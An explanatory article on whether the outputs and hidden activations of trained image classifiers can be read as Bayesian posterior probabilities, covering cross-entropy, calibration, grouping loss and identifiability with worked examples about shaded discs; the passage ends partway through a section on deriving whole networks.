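# Can the internal activations of trained vision networks be read as probabilistic beliefs?

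## What would it mean for a vision network to hold a probabilistic belief?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as cat, chicken and dog. Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which compute these scores through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The chain produces thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, and it is not obvious what, if anything, they represent. One suggestion comes from the study of brains. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) notes that many researchers credit humans and other animals with using probability distributions when they decide under uncertainty. Perhaps the intermediate numbers in a trained network are also probabilities, such as the probability that a surface bulges outward or that the light comes from the left. This suggestion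 has to be stated more exactly than it usually is before anyone can test it.

### From pixels to class scores

To a classifier, a picture is an array of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. The network passes this array through a stack of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that picture. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the whole step for layer ℓ as

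h(ℓ) = φ( W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1) )

where h is the list of activations in a layer, W the table of weights and φ the nonlinear function. Networks for images usually save on weights by sliding one small set of them across the whole picture, so that the same pattern of light and dark has the same effect wherever it appears.

In *Foundations of Computer Vision*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman call the units between the inputs and the outputs "hidden", but anyone who has the network can record their activations exactly. The difficulty is saying what the recorded numbers stand for.

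The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a final step called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

p(class j) = exp(logit j) / Σ exp(logit k)

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example in which a picture gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is about 3.3 times as probable.

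The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using a large set of pictures that people have labelled. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is 0.37 if it shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. *Introduction to Learning*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of a network that assigns about 40 per cent to the correct answer for a photograph of a guitarfish, so the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. After each batch of pictures, training shifts every weight in every layer slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

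The training labels specify what the network should output but not what its hidden units should compute, so the hidden activations become whatever helped reduce the loss. Once training stops, the weights of an ordinary classifier are fixed, so the same picture always produces the same activations. Since the activations are not random, any connection they have to probability must come from what they represent and how the rest of the network uses them.

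### One picture, many scenes

Vision involves probability because an image does not fully determine the scene behind it. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009) point out in *Where is the light?* that projecting a three-dimensional scene onto a flat surface loses information about its structure. That information cannot be recovered by deduction. A grey patch, for example, may be grey paint in good light or white paint in shadow. *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above* states that infinitely many arrangements of shapes, surface colours and light sources fit any one image. Machines face the same problem. According to *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers* (2021), a classifier given a single image cannot know the true scene, because infinitely many scenes are compatible with that image.

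Some of those scenes are far more likely than others, however, and probability theory gives a rule for working out by how much. The rule needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over scene causes (properties of the scene that helped to produce the image, such as shape or lighting) and the images they produce. A generative model has two ingredients. The prior, p(s), is the probability of a scene cause s before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood, p(x | s), is the probability of getting image x if s is the case. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the scene cause given the image:

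p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x)

The term p(x) is the overall probability of the image, summed over every scene that could have produced it. Dividing by p(x) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The prior's influence is easiest to see in an example from outside vision. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a virus test that is right 80 per cent of the time, used in a population where one person in a thousand carries the virus. A positive result raises the probability of infection from 0.1 per cent to only 0.4 per cent, because so few people are infected that false positives far outnumber true ones. The idea that perception might involve this kind of calculation goes back at least to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who spoke of unconscious inference.

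### A bump or a dent

A picture of a single shaded disc, brighter at the top than at the bottom, could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, because a dent's upper wall catches light from below. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, and that light comes from above with probability 0.8 whatever the shape. Suppose also that these two combinations of shape and lighting always produce exactly this picture, while the other two produce a disc that is darker at the top.

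| Shape | Light | Probability of the pairing | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | Above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Brighter at the top |
| Bump | Below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Darker at the top |
| Dent | Above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Darker at the top |
| Dent | Below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Brighter at the top |

A disc that is brighter at the top therefore appears with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Bumps account for 0.4 of that, so the posterior probability of a bump is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

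The prior over shape was an even split, and a bump and a dent fit the picture equally well, each under the right light. The lean towards "bump" therefore comes entirely from the assumption about light. If the picture is turned upside down, the posterior for a bump drops to 0.2. The posterior for light from above is 0.8 whether the disc is brighter or darker at the top, so the picture alone gives no information about the lighting. It does make shape and lighting dependent on each other, so anyone who learned where the light came from would also know the shape.

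People resolve the ambiguity in the same direction. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* describes experiments by Ramachandran in which viewers saw discs brighter at the top as bulging and discs darker at the top as hollow. Liu and Todd (2004) print one shaded image twice, the second time upside down, and what looks like a small bump in the first looks like a small dimple in the second.

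The example simplifies a model that Stone and colleagues fitted to human judgements. In their model, light could come from any direction around a circle, and each picture was consistent with exactly two directions, 180 degrees apart, one for each shape. Observers judged pictures for 36 lighting directions, 32 times each. The recovered priors differed from person to person, gave some probability to every direction, and peaked above and to the left. The preference for seeing hollows was between 0.49 and 0.51 for every observer, close to the assumed even split.

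The even split is doubtful as a description of the world, though. Solid objects are convex overall, so Liu and Todd consider convex patches of surface more common than concave ones, and they hold that observers exploit this. If 60 per cent of cases were bumps, the posterior for a bump would rise from 0.8 to about 0.86. The toy disc also has no surroundings, whereas most photographs contain shadows and highlights that reveal the lighting. *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above* reports that such cues override the human prior even when people can barely perceive them. The figure of 0.8 is therefore a convenience, but the example is useful because its correct posterior is beyond dispute, so a network's activations can be compared with it.

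### Three claims about a network

Suppose we train a classifier on many of these discs, labeled "bump" or "dent". Given a disc that is brighter at the top, it returns 0.8 for "bump", which means that the logit for "bump" exceeds the logit for "dent" by log 4, or about 1.39. Someone who says this network "has a posterior" could be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The output claim is that the network's final scores are posterior probabilities over the classes. The evidence for this comes from training. Xie (2025) explains in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* that cross-entropy loss pushes the outputs towards the posterior of an ideal observer who has access to the generative model behind the data, and there is a proof for an idealised case. The format of the scores is not evidence, because softmax turns any logits, even those of an untrained network,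 into positive numbers that add up to one. The output claim also covers only the classes the network has labels for. A network with the labels "bump" and "dent" has no output for the direction of the light, and one with the names of fish has no output for shape or light.

The information claim holds that a network's hidden activations carry information from which a posterior could be computed. Suppose one hidden unit's activation is the brightness of the top half of the disc minus the brightness of the bottom half. Whenever that number is positive, anyone who knows how often light comes from above can work out that the disc is a bump with probability 0.8. The unit doesn't encode how often light comes from above, so the person doing the calculation has to supply it. The raw pixels also meet this standard. Lippl and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires in proportion to the speed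 of a car. An ideal observer could combine the firing rate with a prior and some assumptions about noise to infer a distribution over speeds. If that were enough to make the neuron's activity probabilistic, every representation would be probabilistic, a result they call "pan-probabilism". The information claim is therefore often true, because it is so easy to satisfy.

The representation claim is much more demanding, because it requires the hidden activations themselves to represent a posterior over scene causes and the rest of the network to use them as one. This is the claim we are testing when we ask whether activations are beliefs. For it to be true, some activation, or some pattern across many, has to represent how probable a bump is, and not merely a difference in brightness that happens to go along with it. Later computations also have to use that quantity according to the rules of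 probability.

Later stages can use the probabilities to choose an action when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a robot must choose how to cross the disc, and treating a dent as a bump carries a loss of 5, while treating a bump as a dent carries a loss of 1. If the posterior probability of a bump is 0.8, acting on "bump" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and acting on "dent" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The robot does better to act on "dent", even though a bump is more likely. If the internal state registered only "bump", the most probable answer, later stages would have no probabilities to weigh against the losses.

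The representation claim doesn't specify a format. Lippl and colleagues list several candidates from the literature, including an entire distribution, random samples from it, and summary figures such as its mean and variance. One number is enough to represent the probability that a shape is a bump rather than a dent, but a distribution over every possible direction of light needs more. The claim also doesn't require Bayes' rule to be written down somewhere in the network, since requiring the full mathematical apparatus would exclude most animals, and most people most of the time, from holding probabilistic beliefs.

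Correct outputs do not establish the representation claim. In the disc example, a network could score perfectly with the equivalent of a two-entry table that gives 0.8 when the disc is brighter at the top and 0.2 when it is darker at the top. The correct calculation sums over the possible lighting conditions, but nothing in the table corresponds to the light.

"Belief" here means a graded internal state about the scene, the kind of state that the representation claim describes, and implies nothing about consciousness. Writers on Bayesian statistics already use the word in a similarly minimal sense. Valdenegro-Toro, for example, describes the prior as a previous belief about a hypothesis and the posterior as an updated one.

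### Probabilities over weights

There is a family of systems called Bayesian neural networks, and it would be natural to assume that they settle the matter by design. They do not, because their probabilities are about something else. An ordinary network has a single number for each weight. In a Bayesian neural network some or all of the weights have probability distributions instead, and Bayes' rule applies to the weights w given the training data D:

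p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To classify an image x, such a network averages the predictions of many possible settings of its weights, giving each setting as much say as its posterior probability warrants:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners approximate it, for instance by sampling weight settings from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Arbel and colleagues present the approach as a remedy for several problems, including the overconfidence of ordinary networks.

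The uncertainty in p(w | D) is about which weights are right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro calls this model uncertainty and separates it from data uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. The uncertainty about the disc is data uncertainty. A million more labelled discs would let us estimate the 0.8 to several decimal places, but they would not show whether the disc in this particular picture is a bump. A Bayesian neural network trained on all of them could have almost no uncertainty left about its weights while its hidden units tracked only brightness differences. But a network with one fixed number per weight could contain an activation that represents the 0.8 and is used as a probability in later decisions.

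## Are a classifier's outputs posterior probabilities?

There is a proof that a classifier's final scores are posterior probabilities, but it applies only to an ideal network with unlimited data. How close real networks come to that ideal is a harder question.

### Why the loss is lowest at the posterior

Take one image x. Let P(c | x) be the true posterior probability of class c, and q(c | x) the probability that the network outputs for it. If the same image turned up again and again, each class would be correct a fraction P(c | x) of the time, so the cross-entropy loss, −log q(c | x) for the correct class c, would average

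L(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log q(c | x)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x) splits this average into two parts:

L(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x) + Σ P(c | x) log [ P(c | x) / q(c | x) ]

The first part is the entropy of the posterior. It measures how unpredictable the label remains for someone who already knows the posterior, and no change to the network's weights can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the output. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q(c | x) equals P(c | x) for every class. Averaging over all images gives

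expected cross-entropy = average entropy of the posterior + average KL divergence

so the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior for every image that can occur.

For the disc that is brighter at the top, the posterior for "bump" is 0.8. A network that outputs q for "bump" therefore has an average loss of −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

| Output for "bump" | Average loss | Part due to KL divergence |
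|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

An output of 0.99 is much worse than an output of 0.5, because one disc in five is a dent, and each dent incurs a loss of 4.6 when the output is 0.99.

Training can produce an output of 0.8 even though no example carries that label. Of every thousand discs that are brighter at the top, about 800 are labeled "bump" and 200 "dent". Each "bump" example raises the logit for "bump" in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the network's output for "bump", and each "dent" example lowers it in proportion to q. These changes cancel when 800(1 − q) = 200q, which gives q = 0.8.

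*Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gave short proofs of this result for cross-entropy and squared error, and traced the two-class result for squared error to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart. Xie's proof and simulations follow theirs, but Xie also works through softmax outputs, which the 1991 paper discussed without a proof. A loss whose only minimum is at the true probabilities is now called "strictly proper", and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) calls cross-entropy the canonical example.

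Richard and Lippmann also pointed out that a conventional Bayesian classifier estimates the likelihood and the prior separately and then multiplies them, whereas a network estimates the posterior directly. The derivation does not specify how the network's hidden layers compute this estimate.

### Simulations with a known posterior

Xie tested the result on three problems simple enough to compute the exact posterior with Bayes' rule. In each, a network received a number from one of two equally common classes, both with bell-shaped distributions. In the first problem, the classes had means of 0 and 3 and the same spread. After 100 batches of training examples, the network's outputs were nearly identical to the posterior.

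In the second problem, one class had a mean of 0 and was twice as spread out as the other, which had a mean of 1. The wider class is more probable at both extremes, so the posterior crosses one half twice. The network needed about 1,000 batches to reproduce this posterior reasonably well. The third problem differed only in that the narrower class had a mean of 3. The network learned the left-hand crossing, but even after 10,000 batches its outputs further right were far from the posterior.

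Xie suggests that a lack of data on the right may be the cause, and some arithmetic supports this. In the second problem, the right-hand crossing is near 2.9, and about 5 per cent of examples fall beyond it. In the third, it is near 6.4, and only about 0.05 per cent do. Because the expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs, a large error in that region adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to remove it.

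Richard and Lippmann found much the same thing in 1991. They trained three kinds of network on 4,000 examples per class, and the outputs closely matched the known posteriors where inputs were common. Where inputs were rare, one kind's outputs were erratic and another's fell to zero whatever the posterior was. The match also got worse when they cut the examples to 1,000 per class or the hidden units from 24 to 4.

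### What a real network needs

The shortage of data is worse with photographs, because almost every photograph is unique and has only one label. A network flexible enough to memorise its training set could bring the training loss close to zero by outputting nearly 1 for every recorded label. Those outputs would be posteriors only if no image were ambiguous. The proof concerns the average loss over everything the generative model could produce, so it applies only when there is enough data for a low loss on the training images to mean a low loss on new ones. According to *Generative Cross-Entropy*, cross-entropy training on small data sets falls far short of its theoretical guarantee.

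Limiting the network's capacity makes memorising harder, but it can also leave the network unable to represent the posterior. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example using logistic regression, which amounts to a network with no hidden layers. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the other between −1 and 3. The two are equally likely where they overlap, so the posterior is 0.5 between −1 and 1 and jumps to 0 or 1 on either side. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss passes through 0.7 inside the overlap, where the posterior is 0.5.

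Training also has to find the minimum, but the usual algorithms reach only an approximate local minimum. Richard and Lippmann had to choose their training step size carefully because small changes in it affected the outputs' accuracy.

Some training methods change which output minimizes the loss. Label smoothing, which Valdenegro-Toro describes, replaces a label such as (1, 0, 0) with a softer one such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The related method mixup blends pairs of training images together with their labels. Suppose we smoothed the disc labels so that "bump" counted as 0.9 bump and 0.1 dent, and "dent" as the reverse. For a disc whose true posterior for "bump" is 0.8, the loss would then be lowest at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so a perfectly trained network would output 0.74 instead of 0.8.

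Even a network that meets all these conditions gives the posterior only for the distribution its training examples came from. If the light had come from above in 95 per cent of the training discs, the correct output for the same picture would be 0.95. This also applies to photographs. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images in 1,000 classes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) notes that over a hundred of these classes are breeds of dog. The classes are roughly equal in size, so at least one training image in ten shows a dog. A network that outputs 0.3 for "golden retriever" when given a blurred shape may therefore be giving a sound posterior for ImageNet but a poor one for a setting where dogs are less common.

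For the same reason, Richard and Lippmann warned against the common practice of adding examples of easily confused patterns. When only the class frequencies differ, simply rescaling the outputs can correct them. Other changes are harder to repair, and for photographs nobody has the generative model needed to compute the correct posterior. Xie therefore calls the interpretation hypothetical, meaning that the outputs approximate the posterior someone could calculate if they found such a model.

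### Calibration

Without the generative model, researchers usually check calibration, which is a weaker property. A classifier is calibrated if its output probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the images on which its most probable class gets about 0.8, that class should be correct for about 80 per cent. The probability of the top class is commonly called the network's confidence.

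The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n test images into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

ECE = Σ (|Bⱼ| / n) × | accuracy(Bⱼ) − confidence(Bⱼ) |

Here is a made-up classifier tested on 1,000 images.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
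|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.065, and it is overconfident in every bin. This form of ECE uses only the top class's probability, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

A network that outputs the true posterior is calibrated, because 80 per cent of images with a posterior of 0.8 for a class belong to that class. Poor calibration is therefore evidence against the output claim, but good calibration is much weaker evidence for it. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers 0.5 for "bump" is perfectly calibrated on our discs, since half of them are bumps. Its ECE is zero, but its loss is 0.69 when 0.50 is possible, and no disc has a posterior of 0.5. It would also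 pass a check that Richard and Lippmann recommended, that the average output for each class should match how often the class occurs.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's outputs are posteriors either. Suppose half the discs have a grassy background and half a studio background, and light comes from above 90 per cent of the time on grass but only 70 per cent of the time in the studio. A classifier that does not use the background would give every disc that is brighter at the top a 0.8 probability of being a bump. That output is calibrated, and calling all these discs bumps gives the best possible accuracy. But the true posterior is 0.9 for the discs on grass and 0.7 for those in the studio.

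Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error "grouping loss", because the classifier groups images whose posteriors differ. The average KL divergence in the derivation above is the sum of a calibration loss and a grouping loss, and ECE can detect only the calibration loss. In the backgrounds example, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is about 0.03.

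Grouping loss is hard to measure when the true posterior is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound by taking images with similar confidence, grouping them by the activations in the network's last hidden layer, and comparing accuracy between groups. In 15 networks trained on ImageNet, they found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This weakly supports the claim that the outputs are posterior probabilities, though a lower bound near zero can't show that the loss is absent. On paintings, toys and other renditions of the same objects, they found substantial grouping loss in most networks. One network, after a correction that made it calibrated overall, was still strongly overconfident on some of these images and underconfident on others.

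There is also reason to expect calibration without an accurate posterior. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.8, would lower its expected loss. A deep network can carry out such a relabelling with a few extra layers, so they think it plausible that thorough training finds any improvement of this kind. A network can make all these improvements, and so be calibrated, without having learned that grass changes the odds.

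### How well calibrated are current classifiers?

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training that fitted small data sets exactly, so that lowering the training loss no longer lowered the loss on new images. Minderer and colleagues found that newer networks were both better calibrated and more accurate, which for a while suggested that the problem might go away by itself.

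At least on ImageNet, the error has changed from overconfidence to underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found that the recent networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Softened labels would produce this sort of underconfidence, as the figure of 0.74 for the disc illustrates. The paper lists such training methods among the possible causes, alongside network design and the scale of the training data, but does not test them separately.

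Temperature scaling removed much of the error. It divides all the logits by a single number, chosen on held-out images, which makes every output more or less confident without changing the top class. This cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt's raw scores are therefore a poor estimate of the posterior, but mostly because its logits are on the wrong scale. The ImageNet results did not fully hold for medical images, where ConvNeXt and the older ResNet were better calibrated than the transformers.

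The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still says that neural networks that remain miscalibrated are usually overconfident. Measurements by Hekler and colleagues show that this can no longer be safely assumed for image classifiers, although newer networks than the ones they tested are now in use.

In models that combine images with language, whether scores can be read as probabilities depends heavily on the training loss. CLIP-family networks learn to pick the caption that fits an image from among competing captions. *Language as a Label* (2025), which used such models to classify everyday postures, found that rescaling their scores with a single temperature brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. This worked less well for SigLIP, which is trained to score each pairing of image and caption independently. SigLIP's scores reflect how well a caption fits an image,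 rather than the probability that this caption alone is the right one.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collects several reports of overconfidence in models that answer questions about images in words. In one report, models generated text expressing nearly 100 per cent confidence in objects that were not in the picture. The proof about softmax outputs over a list of classes does not cover confidence expressed in generated text.

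### Distorted and unfamiliar images

As noise obscures a picture, the picture carries less information about its class, so the posterior should approach the prior. With 1,000 equally common classes, the probability should become almost evenly spread. Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly three well-known networks spread their output probabilities as twelve kinds of distortion grew stronger. The outputs generally became more uncertain. But with uniform noise, and with "eidolon" distortions that scramble the structure of an image, the outputs of all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher distortion levels. ResNet-152's outputs also became more certain again with strong blurring, and it classified almost every image with heavy uniform noise as a bottle.

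An ideal observer who knew about the noise would not behave like this. The behaviour is still compatible with the proof, because such images are so rare in the training distribution that they carry almost no weight in the expected loss. Training on noisy images helps only with the kind of noise used in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on every distortion but one, leaving out either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Accuracy on the missing kind was between 11 and 14 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing and over 70 per cent for a network trained on that kind.

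The more recent networks tested by Hekler and colleagues appear to cope better. Across 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the ECE of the older networks rose with severity, while that of the recent ones fell. The improvement is partly a coincidence. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which offsets the recent networks' initial underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence removes this offset, and at the highest severity EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Hekler and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy but did not test whether certainty rises again as the picture disappears, so their results don't show that the effect found in 2018 has gone.

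Inputs from outside the trained classes cause a different difficulty. Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, argue that a softmax output is a posterior conditional on the input belonging to one of the trained classes. They simulated four classes of points on a plane and trained networks on three. In one version, 94 per cent of all points belong to the fourth class. For a point at the centre of that class, Bayes' rule gives the closest trained class a probability of nearly 0.8 if we count only the three trained classes, but less than 0.01 if we count all four. More training on the three classes could not correct this, because the three outputs must add up to one and none of them stands for the fourth class.

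## Does the result for outputs extend to the hidden layers?

The proof about cross-entropy concerns the network's output scores. It also constrains the last hidden layer, because the logits are just weighted sums of that layer's activations. It barely constrains earlier layers, so any probabilistic reading of those needs a separate justification.

### The last hidden layer

Let h be the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The logit for class j is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant called the bias:

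logit j = w(j) · h + b(j)

Differences between logits are log ratios of output probabilities, so if the outputs match the posterior, then for any classes j and k

log [ P(j | x) / P(k | x) ] = (w(j) − w(k)) · h + b(j) − b(k)

The log odds between any two classes are therefore a linear function of the last layer's activations, whatever the earlier layers do. These log odds are as accurate as the outputs are as estimates of the posterior.

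A network for the shaded discs could have a single unit in its last hidden layer, with an activation of log 4 (about 1.39) when the disc is brighter at the top and −log 4 when it is darker at the top. This activation is the logit for "bump", and the logit for "dent" is always 0. For a disc that is brighter at the top, softmax converts log 4 and 0 into probabilities of 0.8 for "bump" and 0.2 for "dent", which is the correct posterior.

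The activation here is the log posterior odds of a bump, but nothing in the network corresponds to the light. An observer with a probability for each pairing of shape and light who learned that the light came from below could rule out two pairings and conclude that the disc is a dent. An observer with only the number log 4 could not tell that the answer depended on the light.

Whether we can read the unit's activation as the log odds of a bump depends on the weights that follow. If we double the activation and halve the outgoing weight, the activation becomes 2.77, or log 16, but the output is still 0.8. Reading the new activation as log odds would give a probability of 0.94.

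Mixing units obscures the probability further. We can add a second unit, m, which measures the photograph's overall brightness and has an outgoing weight of zero, and then replace the original unit, u, and m with two units, u + m and u − m, each with an outgoing weight of one half.

| Picture | u | m | u + m | u − m | Log odds of a bump | Output for "bump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter at top, dim photograph | 1.39 | 1 | 2.39 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0.8 |
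| Brighter at top, bright photograph | 1.39 | 3 | 4.39 | −1.61 | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| Darker at top, bright photograph | −1.39 | 3 | 1.61 | −4.39 | −1.39 | 0.2 |

The outputs are the same, but neither mixed unit tracks the probability of a bump. Between the first two rows, both activations change a good deal while the probability stays at 0.8. In general, for any invertible matrix A, a network with activations Ah and outgoing weights wA⁻¹ has the same outputs as one with activations h and weights w, because the two changes cancel. If a layer ends in a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the preceding weights cannot produce every such mixture, but they can still rescale each unit by any positive amount.

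This freedom is limited. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks of this form give the same probabilities for every input, a linear map converts one network's last-layer activations into the other's. Equal probabilities mean equal log odds, so each pair of classes gives one linear equation connecting the two sets of activations. If the layer has M units, solving for one network's activations in terms of the other's takes M independent equations, and therefore at least M + 1 classes.

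Some well-known classifiers meet that condition and others don't. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, studied two networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their vision transformer has 768 activations in its last hidden layer, so 1,000 classes can be enough. Their ResNet-50 has 2,048. Since 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent equations, its activations can vary in at least 1,049 directions without changing any output. The result for outputs does not apply to whatever those directions encode.

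One layer further back, the activations also lose their linear relation to the logits, because at least one nonlinear function lies between them. Correct outputs imply only that the later layers can compute the class posterior from these activations, just as the whole network can compute it from the pixels.

### A unit that computes an exact posterior

Another approach starts from probability theory and tries to arrive at the network. It succeeds completely in one case, which McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, works through in detail. Let s be a scene cause that is either present or absent, and let e₁ to eₙ be pieces of evidence. Writing Bayes' rule once for "s" and once for "not s", and dividing, removes the overall probability of the evidence:

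p(s | e₁…eₙ) / p(not s | e₁…eₙ) = [ p(s) / p(not s) ] × [ p(e₁…eₙ | s) / p(e₁…eₙ | not s) ]

Now assume that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that for anyone who already knows whether s is present, one piece of evidence gives no information about another. The last factor then splits into a product with one likelihood ratio for each piece, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

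log posterior odds = log [ p(s) / p(not s) ] + Σ log [ p(eᵢ | s) / p(eᵢ | not s) ]

A unit does the same calculation when it adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose each input is 1 when its piece of evidence is present and 0 otherwise. If the bias is the log prior odds and each weight is the log-likelihood ratio of its piece of evidence, the unit's total is the log posterior odds. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−total)), converts log odds into a probability, so the activation of a sigmoid unit with these weights is exactly p(s | e₁…eₙ).

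Training can find such a solution. *Probability matching in perceptrons* reports that perceptrons, a simple type of network, learned to match the probability of a reward accurately when the cues gave independent signals about it.

Conditional independence is the hard condition to meet with images. Suppose we photograph the same disc on two days, and the light falls from above with probability 0.8 on each day independently. If both photographs are brighter at the top, each multiplies the odds of a bump by 4. The odds become 16 to 1, so the posterior is 0.94, which is what the sigmoid unit computes. But if we take both photographs within a second, under the same light, the second adds no evidence and the correct posterior stays at 0.8. A unit with the same two weights would still produce 0.94, because it would count the same evidence twice.

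The inputs to units inside an image classifier are usually correlated, like the two photographs taken a second apart, because they come from overlapping patches of one picture, taken by one camera in the same light. McClelland accepts that conditional independence is unlikely to hold exactly, and suggests treating strongly correlated elements as a single piece of evidence. His own example satisfies the assumption by construction, because it uses letters built from separate strokes, each with an independent chance of error. Hidden units in a classifier also have no label for the cause they are supposed to detect. Most are no longer sigmoid units, and a ReLU activation can exceed 1, so it cannot be a probability as it stands.

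### One unit, many generative models

The way the inputs encode evidence already makes it difficult to run the derivation backwards and read the prior and likelihoods off a trained unit. McClelland gives each feature two inputs, one for "present" and one for "absent". *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, uses the more common arrangement of one input per feature, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. An absent feature is also evidence, but an input of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the bias has to include that evidence. Each weight becomes the log-likelihood ratio for the feature being present minus the ratio for it being absent, and the bias becomes the log prior odds plus the sum of the absence ratios for all the features.

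For the disc, let the input be 1 if the top is brighter and 0 otherwise. The weight is then log 4 − log ¼ = 2.77, and the bias is 0 + log ¼ = −1.39. The total is 1.39 when the top is brighter and −1.39 when it isn't, so the unit's activation is 0.8 or 0.2, which is the correct probability of a bump in each case. Half of all discs are bumps, but someone who read the bias as the log prior odds would conclude that only one in five is.

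The same weight and bias also fit images with different statistics. Suppose that 22 per cent of discs are bumps, and that 14 per cent of bumps and 1 per cent of dents are brighter at the top. Bayes' rule again gives about 0.8 for a disc that is brighter at the top and 0.2 for one that is not. This is a small example of what Lippl and colleagues call model indeterminacy, which means that any computation counts as probabilistic inference under some generative model. The fact that a unit can be given a Bayesian description is therefore not evidence about the unit. Evidence would have to show that the generative model in the description is the one that the training images came from, or one that the rest of the network relies on.

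Priors do affect biases. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* describes a network in which hidden units that responded more to the more common class developed a higher bias on average, while the average of their incoming weights did not change. But this is a tendency across a population of units, and the disc example shows why one unit's bias cannot simply be converted into a prior.

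### Deriving a whole network

Some researchers have tried to derive entire networks in this way. The most developed attempt is *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016), which defines a generative model of images and shows that a procedure for inferring its hidden variables consists of the same operations as a convolutional network.

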